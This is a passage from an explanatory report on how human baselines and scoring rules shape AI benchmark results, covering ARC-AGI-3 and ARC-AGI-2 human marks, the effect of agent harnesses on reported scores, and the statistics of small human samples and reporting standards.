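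The official action limit is five times the human number. The paper calls its effect negligible, because a level completed that slowly would score at most 4% anyway. That is true of the level itself, but an agent that can't finish level 2 within the limit never sees levels 3 to 6, which carry most of the weight, and it might have played them well once it understood the game. People had no limit on actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score under the looser limits in *VISTA* suggests that the official limits lower some agents' scores.

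### Best, second-best or median

At launch, the mark on each level was the second-lowest number of actions that any first-time player had needed. In April 2026 ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median player. Suppose ten people try a level and five complete it, in 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 actions. An agent that completes it in 40 actions would get very different scores:

| Player who sets the mark | Mark (actions) | Agent's score |
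|---|---|---|
| Best | 20 | 25% |
| Second-best | 30 | 56% |
| Median of those who completed it | 40 | 100% |
| Median of all ten | none, since half never finished | above any human mark |

ARC Prize says it made the change to reduce the effect of luck. On at least one level, players could not tell at the start which way was shortest, and anyone who chose wrong could no longer finish in the fewest actions. When the second-best player set the mark, one such choice could largely determine a score. ARC Prize raised the cap from 100% to 115% at the same time, because a player could be well ahead of the mark on every level but one and still score below 100%.

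Both reasons are sound, and the median is a better mark for typical play. ARC Prize puts the net effect at half a percentage point, for people as well as AI. That is surprisingly little for people, given that the average of all ten players' scores on the level rises from 30% to 40% in the invented example.

The change also leaves the mark the same on levels that only two or three people complete. The new rule uses the median player, or the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even. With two or three finishers, that is the second-fastest player, the same as under the old rule. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished, so the mark for the last level is unchanged.

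The new mark is the median among players who completed the level, though the April post describes it as more typical human play. The September post announcing GPT-6 Astra's result mistakenly compares the agent with "the median tested human", but later defines the mark correctly. If fewer than half of the players complete a level, the median tested human doesn't complete it.

The group of players completing each level also shrinks during a game. Everyone who tries a game plays level 1, but only those who have solved all the earlier levels get to play the last one, so the marks on late levels, which count the most, come from the stronger players. In the public game bp35, for example, only two of 14 players completed the ninth and last level, which is worth a fifth of the game's score, so an agent's result on that level depends on the slower of those two players.

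### What "100% solvable" means

*ARC-AGI-3* says in its abstract that people "can solve 100% of the environments", while the leading AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1%. A game was admitted only if at least two people had solved it, and the researchers revised or dropped games that failed, so the human figure would be 100% for any final set of games.

ARC Prize has published how many people tried and solved each of the public games. These are some of them:

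| Game | Levels | Attempts | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 6 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| lp85 | 8 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 6 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 9 | 14 | 2 | 14% |
| All 25 games | 183 | 342 | 145 | 42% |

Players therefore solved these games in 42% of attempts. Excluding lp85, which has an unusually high 54 attempts, raises the share to 45%. Only six of the 25 games were solved by more than half of their players. The share is probably lower for the private games, which are harder and determine the official scores, but ARC Prize has released no attempts for those.

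People who failed to finish a game often came close. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels. The paper counts 1,614 completed levels in the public games, about 63% of the 2,543 there would have been if all 342 attempts had finished every level.

In *momom2's shortform*, a LessWrong post, momom2 criticises the paper for never saying what the average person would score under the agents' rules, and compares the contrast between 100% and less than 1% to p-hacking, the practice of trying out analyses until one gives the desired result. The public data allow a partial answer, because ARC Prize lists how far every player got in five games (ar25, ft09, ka59, r11l and vc33). If each player had been at least as efficient as the human mark on every level they completed, they would have averaged 67%. Their true average must be lower, since about half of the people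 who complete a level need more actions than the mark. These five games are also easier than the rest, with 56% of attempts successful.

momom2 is right that the two figures in the abstract measure different things. An agent that completes only the first of six levels, with twice the human number of actions, scores 1.2%. A score below 1% therefore doesn't mean that an agent solved one game in a hundred, and people did not score 100% on the same scale. But the average person would perhaps score around 50%, so the gap at launch was still very large. momom2 also exaggerates in calling the score close to a test of whether an agent matches the best human. The best player never set the mark, and since April an ordinary finisher has set it.

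The foundation answers that its claim is about solvability. Its April post repeats that the benchmark is "100% solvable by humans" and explains that at least two people, typically five or more, beat each game, out of "a small uncontrolled panel of around ten members of the general public". The claim is accurate in this form, and 16 of the 25 public games have five or more solvers.

Two solvers are weak evidence that people in general can solve a game. If only one person in ten can solve it, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten players will do so and the game will pass. With 14 players, as in bp35, the chance is 42%. ARC Prize tested 414 candidate games to get 135, so a few of those that passed could well be games that most people would never solve. Two solvers are enough to show that a game can be solved without training, but they don't justify reading "humans: 100%" as the score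 of a single person.

### The same dispute over ARC-AGI-2

Readers had already misunderstood the human score for the previous benchmark, ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), in which the player sees a few examples of a pattern on coloured grids and applies it to a new one. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, another forum post, traces the confusion to ARC Prize's leaderboard. The leaderboard listed the human score for ARC-AGI-1 as 98%, which was the score of one person who had attempted all 100 private tasks. It listed the human score for ARC-AGI-2 as 100%, which meant that at least two people had solved each task. ARC-AGI-2 therefore looked slightly easier for people than ARC-AGI-1, though it was designed to be harder.

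The post estimates the average participant's score from a chart in ARC Prize's technical report. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 tasks used for official scores, out of nine or ten who tried, so the average participant scored at most 53%. Two higher figures were also in circulation. The first, 75%, seems to come mainly from the easier public tasks. ARC Prize's website gave the second, 60%, without naming the set of tasks, and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (Bouchard, 2025) used it as the score of typical people off the street.

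The foundation has sometimes claimed more than that people can solve the tasks. In *AI's Achilles Heel*, a Scientific American interview about the benchmarks, its representative said that "the average human can do these tasks". The average human can do about half of them if the estimate of 53% is right.

When agents counted as having overtaken people depended on whether the human baseline was 53% or 100%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, about level with the average participant, and a system built on Gemini 3 Pro had passed that mark. Both were only about halfway to 100%.

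The post offers two explanations for the low human average. Some tasks may have several reasonable answers, so that even a perfect player would often pick the wrong one, or the tasks may simply be hard. GPT-6.2 has since scored 95.8%, which favours the second explanation, because such a score would be nearly impossible if many of the answers were a matter of luck. The author had predicted that nobody would ever pass 95%. However, ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data included many ARC-like tasks, so a model may have learned which of several reasonable answers the designers tend to prefer. The post also notes that people in that study had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, which gave them the same reason to skip hard tasks as the later participants had.

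### From below 1% to 99.9%

At launch, the best model on ARC-AGI-3 was Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 reached 7.78% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

OpenAI disputed the lower of these figures because the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own harness, which kept the reasoning and summarised old material when the record got too long. Using this harness, Sol completed all six levels of cd82, the game that eight of eleven people solved, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official one. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports the foundation's reply that official scores leave out provider-specific settings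 so that models can be compared fairly.

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust harnesses, because a harness can contain a lot of its designers' own thinking about how to play, and a high score then partly measures the designers. In early tests, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the others. On a variant of tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize also released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. This makes results such as that of NVIDIA (2026) hard to interpret. NVIDIA's agent system took Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, but the 100% is on the easier public games, while the 30% appears to be the official score on the semi-private ones.

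In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both ways and published both results. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it decides to write down. With the Provider Adapter, OpenAI's software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. These are the scores on the 55 semi-private games, at six settings for how much the model reasons:

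| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider's harness | Rounded cost, standard | Rounded cost, provider's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

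Changing the harness changed the score by 36 to 80 points. The six scores with the provider's harness lie within about three points of each other, and one game out of 55 is worth 1.8 points, so there is little reason to think that the model plays better at high effort than at maximum. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points to the bottom row, where Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort and OpenAI's harness than it did with maximum effort and the standard harness.

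In the run at maximum effort with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human mark on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected agents to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. It now thinks agents either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people.

The score doesn't show how far an agent surpasses the human mark. An agent that matches the mark on every level gets 100%, and so does one that needs half as many actions. GPT-6.2 reached 100.00% in November, so its score can't go any higher.

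### One human mark and two harnesses

Astra scored 63% in one column and the maximum in the other, measured against the same human mark. Both figures are correct, but each describes the model together with a particular memory. A headline that names only the model leaves out the memory, which ARC Prize also tested.

Constantin describes a misleading comparison that spread after the launch, including in her own publication. It set Astra's 99.9%, from OpenAI's harness, against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, from the standard one. On the standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI writes in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score" and doesn't mention the harness in that sentence.

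Newer models show the same effect, and the harness can even change their order. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports standard scores from the foundation's December results, which can be set beside the best score it lists for each model:

| Model | Standard harness | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

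Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads on best scores. The standard harness is better for comparing models because it is the same for all of them. It also matters to ARC Prize because the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should manage with visible notes alone.

The provider's harness is arguably closer than the standard one to the conditions under which people played in San Francisco. Participants remembered from one move to the next what they had tried, suspected and planned, as Astra could when the software kept its reasoning. OpenAI's harness also seems to contain no advice about the games, unlike the ones that ARC Prize had warned about. But people's memories are vague, and the participants had no scratch pad, so an agent that writes down the coordinates of every object has an aid that they lacked, whichever harness it uses.

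ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, in which the model could write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find a route, another for combat and a third to predict where the patrols would go. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the human participants could not run code. That is reasonable, although people given a computer and enough time might well have done something similar.

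The human mark would probably also change if people played under different conditions. Participants earned $5 for solving a game and nothing extra for solving it in few actions. They had 90 minutes to play, and their successful attempts took a median of 8.1 minutes. Pressing a key to see what happened was often quicker for them than thinking it through. An agent can think for a long time before each move without hurting its score, since only actions count. Part of Astra's 51.7% advantage in actions may therefore arise because people had a reason to save time but not actions.

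Money is another measure, and here people were ahead. ARC Prize puts their pay at $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game. (The foundation also works out what the participants' brains would have cost in electricity, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game.)

The games may also have been less new to the agents than to the people. The foundation keeps the semi-private games secret and made them different from the public ones, so an agent is unlikely to have seen them. But developers have known the format since 2025 and could have trained their models on thousands of similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its first two benchmarks. There is no public evidence that it explains Astra's result. The participants also became familiar with the format during a session, since they played about nine games each.

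Strong results no longer require a large company's model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that ran an openly available model on a single graphics card for nine hours, without internet access, and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of actions and keep files of what they have confirmed and ruled out. According to Faisal, the winner scored 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Such a score is probably higher than an average member of the public would get, but the harness was built for this benchmark, so the score is weaker evidence of how well the model would handle an unfamiliar kind of task.

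ARC Prize says Astra has passed human parity by this measure of efficiency, but adds that it does not claim the model is a general intelligence. The parity claim holds for Astra with OpenAI's harness, measured against people who completed the levels while trying to solve games quickly. A small second study could test how much depends on those conditions. Giving ten new players for each of a few private games a notepad and a bonus for every action saved would be enough to show whether the mark moves by a few per cent or by half.

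## How many players are enough and what papers disclose

About ten people played each game in ARC-AGI-3 and *AI GameStore*, and ten volunteers played every task for Optimus-1's baseline. A different ten people could have produced a very different score. Researchers with few players often have each one play many times, but this helps less than it seems to.

### Why 100 attempts can be worth 27

Suppose ten people each attempt the same Minecraft task ten times, and 17 of the 100 attempts succeed. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the success rate (the typical size of its random error) would be √(0.17 × 0.83 / 100), or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate 95% of the time, would extend 1.96 standard errors either way, from 10% to 24%.

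But attempts by the same person are not independent, because players who know how to find gold will probably keep finding it and the others will probably keep failing. The correlation within a player measures this dependence as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between players. It ranges from 0, where all players have the same chance of success, to 1, where each player either always succeeds or always fails. With a success rate of 17% and a correlation of 0.3, a player who succeeded in one attempt has a 42% chance of succeeding in another, compared with 12% for a player who failed.

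The design effect shows how much this correlation reduces the value of the attempts. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the formula for students who come in seminar groups, and it works equally well for attempts that come from the same player:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of attempts per player. With ten attempts per player and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 attempts give as much information as 100 / 3.7, or about 27, independent ones. The standard error rises to 7.2 points, and the interval widens to about 14 points either way, from 3% to 31%.

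The 0.3 is an assumption, because studies such as Optimus-1's publish neither the correlation nor the individual results needed to calculate it. Other values give quite different intervals for the same 17%:

| Correlation within a player | Design effect | Effective attempts | Interval, points either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 53 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 27 | 14 |
| 0.84 | 8.6 | 12 | 22 |
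| 1 | 10.0 | 10 | 23 |

If two of the ten players succeed in 87% of their attempts and the other eight never do, the correlation between attempts by the same player is 0.84. At a correlation of 1, the effective sample size is just the number of players. Medical surveys have the same problem when they include several patients from one practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that the effective sample size approaches the number of practices as patients within each practice become more alike.

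In seminar groups and similar settings, most correlations lie between 0 and 0.2. Ten attempts by one person at the same task are probably more alike than ten students in one seminar, so 0.3 seems reasonable for a game. The correlation can be much lower when each person does many different tasks. In *HumanVQA*, 100 online participants each answered about 60 different questions about pictures in the easiest viewing condition and got 81.0% right. The published interval, from 79.4% to 82.5%, accounts for differences between participants. It is about one and a half times as wide as it would be if all the answers were independent, which implies a correlation of about 0.02. Even this small correlation more than halves the effective number of answers, because each person gave so many.

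Ignoring the correlation in the Minecraft example makes the standard error 48% too small. An underestimate of this size would not be unusual in tests of language models. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical tests report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

### Intervals for small counts

With few attempts, the usual interval can be wrong even if they are independent. If none of ten attempts succeeds, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, although a player with a true success rate of 20% would fail ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the method on simulated results for which they knew the true rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the usual interval for large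 samples.) With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is similar to adding two successes and two failures before calculating the usual interval. Here are both intervals for some small counts:

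| Successes | Observed rate | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | −5% to 45% | 6% to 51% |
| 11 of 30 | 37% | 19% to 54% | 22% to 54% |
| 22 of 30 | 73% | 58% to 89% | 56% to 86% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

The last three rows are *EviCraft*'s diamond-pickaxe results for DeepSeek v4.1 Flash under the sight rule, the thirty volunteers, and the same model with access to hidden blocks. Each volunteer made only one attempt, so the human figure needs no correction for repeated play.

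When people play more than once, the effective number of attempts can replace n in the Wilson formula. For the 17% with 27 effective attempts, this gives an interval of 7% to 35%. This interval may still be too narrow, because ten players give only a rough estimate of how much players vary. With ten players, the standard correction is to use 2.26 standard errors instead of 1.96, which widens the simple interval from 14 to 16 points either way.

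### Comparing people with the agent

A claim that an agent plays better or worse than people depends on the difference between their scores, so the interval for that difference matters more than the interval for either score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores. The result is always smaller than their sum, so a difference can be clear even if the two intervals overlap. In *EviCraft*, the volunteers were 37 points ahead of the model, and an interval for this difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from 11 to 56 points. If the model had succeeded 13 times instead of 11, its interval would be 27% to 61%, which overlaps the volunteers' 56% to 86%. The interval for the difference would then be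 5 to 50 points, so the volunteers would still be ahead.

Running the agent more often can't make up for a shortage of people. If the human standard error is 7.2 points and the agent's is 3, the difference between their mean scores has a standard error of 7.8. A thousand more runs might reduce the agent's standard error to almost nothing, but the standard error of the difference would stay above 7.2.

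Shared seeds can help. If people and the agent play in the same worlds, a world with diamonds near the surface raises both scores and one without them lowers both, so part of the luck cancels out. The formula then becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where r is the correlation between the two sides' results across worlds. With standard errors of 5 points each and r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 7.1 to 5 points, as much as it would from doubling the number of worlds. Shared seeds don't remove the luck within an attempt. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on 164 programming problems at about 4 points, but at 1 to 2 points after averaging repeated answers to each problem.

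Yi and colleagues used shared worlds in their main experiment on hidden blocks. Within each world, they subtracted an agent's average under one rule from its average under the other, then based the interval on how much the ten differences varied. This gives ten observations rather than fifty. The interval of 11 to 56 points for the volunteers' lead applies only to the one cave where they played.

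### More attempts, more people or more tasks

More attempts by the same players give a better estimate of how good those players are, but only more players give a better estimate for the population. The next table keeps the success rate of 17% and the assumed correlation of 0.3:

| Players | Attempts each | Total attempts | Effective attempts | Interval, points either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 | 14 |
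| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 | 13 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 45 | 11 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 77 | 8 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 7 |

Increasing the number of attempts from 100 to 1,000 with the same ten people narrows the interval by only one point, while spreading the original 100 attempts over 50 people nearly halves it.

With two players, a confidence interval for the average score is practically useless. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes two rats from a population with a true average of 50, each measured ten times. Treating the 20 measurements as independent gives a 95% interval of 32.9 to 40.2, which looks precise but misses the true average. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives −46.3 to 119.4. The second interval is correct, but very wide because two rats provide only one difference from which to estimate how much rats vary. Two players from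 one population who scored 55% and 77% would also give an interval from below 0% to above 100%. GameWorld tested one newcomer and one practised student, so its data can't show how much players vary within either group.

This common mistake is called pseudoreplication. Lazic checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found it in 12% of the papers. Another 36% may have had it but didn't include enough information to tell.

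Testing a player on more tasks gives a better estimate of how they would do on other tasks of the same kind. GameWorld's newcomer, a single student, finished 94 of 170 tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 48% to 63% for that student's success rate on similar tasks. The interval should probably be wider, because the 170 tasks come from only 34 games and someone who is bad at Tetris will probably fail several Tetris tasks. Miller found that accounting for such groups can triple the standard error in reading tests, where many questions share one passage.

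Adding new tasks also helps more than repeating old ones. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking it four times reduces it by half. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two thirds, because the chosen questions might still be unusually easy or hard. Using twice as many questions reduces the variance by half, and using four times as many reduces it by three quarters.

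### The number of players and the cost

The number of players a study needs depends on the size of the gap it has to detect. If people succeed about half the time and the agent's rate is known almost exactly, researchers who want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap need about 9 players for a gap of 30 points, 19 for 20 points and 73 for 10 points. These figures assume ten attempts per player and a correlation of 0.3 between attempts by the same player. Ten players were therefore probably enough to show that Optimus-1 was behind people on iron tasks, where the gap was 39 points. They were too few to detect the nine-point gap on gold tasks, however many attempts they made.

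Researchers can do this calculation, called a power calculation, before they recruit anyone. McCaslin and colleagues recommend it in their reporting standard, STREAM, citing a 2025 position paper by Wei, Paskov and colleagues on rigour and transparency in human baselines. They also cite that paper for the finding that samples are often too small, which makes human scores noisy.

Researchers usually justify small samples by cost. They have to find players, pay them and teach them the controls, while another run of the agent needs only computing time. This is a real constraint for a small team, and STREAM accepts high cost as a reason to have no human baseline at all, preferably with a rough estimate of what one would have cost. A power calculation shows whether the sample a team can afford is large enough to answer the question. If it isn't, the team would do better to test more players on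 fewer tasks, or the paper should make a weaker claim.

More players don't always cost much more, because most of the money pays for playing time. At the $14 an hour that *HumanVQA* paid, 100 half-hour attempts cost $700. If each player also needs half an hour of paid instruction, the total is $770 for ten players and $1,050 for fifty. The extra $280 would narrow the interval in the table from ±14 points to ±8. But each of the fifty players would make only two attempts and so get less practice. This suits a baseline of newcomers better than one of practised players.

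### What papers disclose

Many papers with a human baseline omit the number of participants, though it is easy to report. *HumanVQA* audited 101 image benchmarks and found that 28 of the 49 reports with a human baseline don't state this number, and only one gives the screen resolution. GPT-4o found the relevant passages, and one of the researchers checked every entry. The audit doesn't cover games, where reporting may be better or worse.

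STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, asks for more than this and separates the minimum from what a report needs for full credit:

| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Players | how many, and their qualifications | how the researchers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | suitable summary figures, such as the mean | uncertainty, reasons for choosing these figures, and differences between the human and AI tests |
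| Conditions | time allowed and resources available | incentives, time actually spent, and any problems |

Under the standard, a report without a human baseline has to explain why and offer another comparison, such as thresholds set by experts. The standard sets no minimum number of players. For games, it would need a few additions, above all the controls, the seeds and the number of attempts per player.

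The Optimus-1 paper meets the minimum for players and results but not for conditions, because it doesn't state whether the volunteers could look up recipes. STREAM also requires these details in the report itself, even if somebody else collected the human scores, so a paper that reprints an older baseline, as *Optimus-2* did, would have to repeat them.

Large companies' reports have also had gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which the reports predate. All three used versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Readers therefore couldn't properly judge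 the difference between people and AI from any of the three reports.

Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to Google's results for six tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had to select every correct answer, while Gemini had to pick only one. This difference can change scores substantially, since o3 scored 59% on the easier version and 44% on the harder one.

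*HumanVQA* shows how much test conditions can change a human score. People answered 66.9% of its questions correctly after seeing the picture for 80 milliseconds, and 81.0% when they read the question first and could look as long as they liked. Of the 20 models tested, 13 beat people under the first condition and six under the second.

A missing detail can make a human score impossible to interpret, even if the original study was careful. V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, has a published human accuracy of 98.95%. On a sample of its questions, participants in *HumanVQA* reached 60.6% even with unlimited time, perhaps because they couldn't make out the details at the size shown. A model that scored 80% would be well below the first human score but well above the second.
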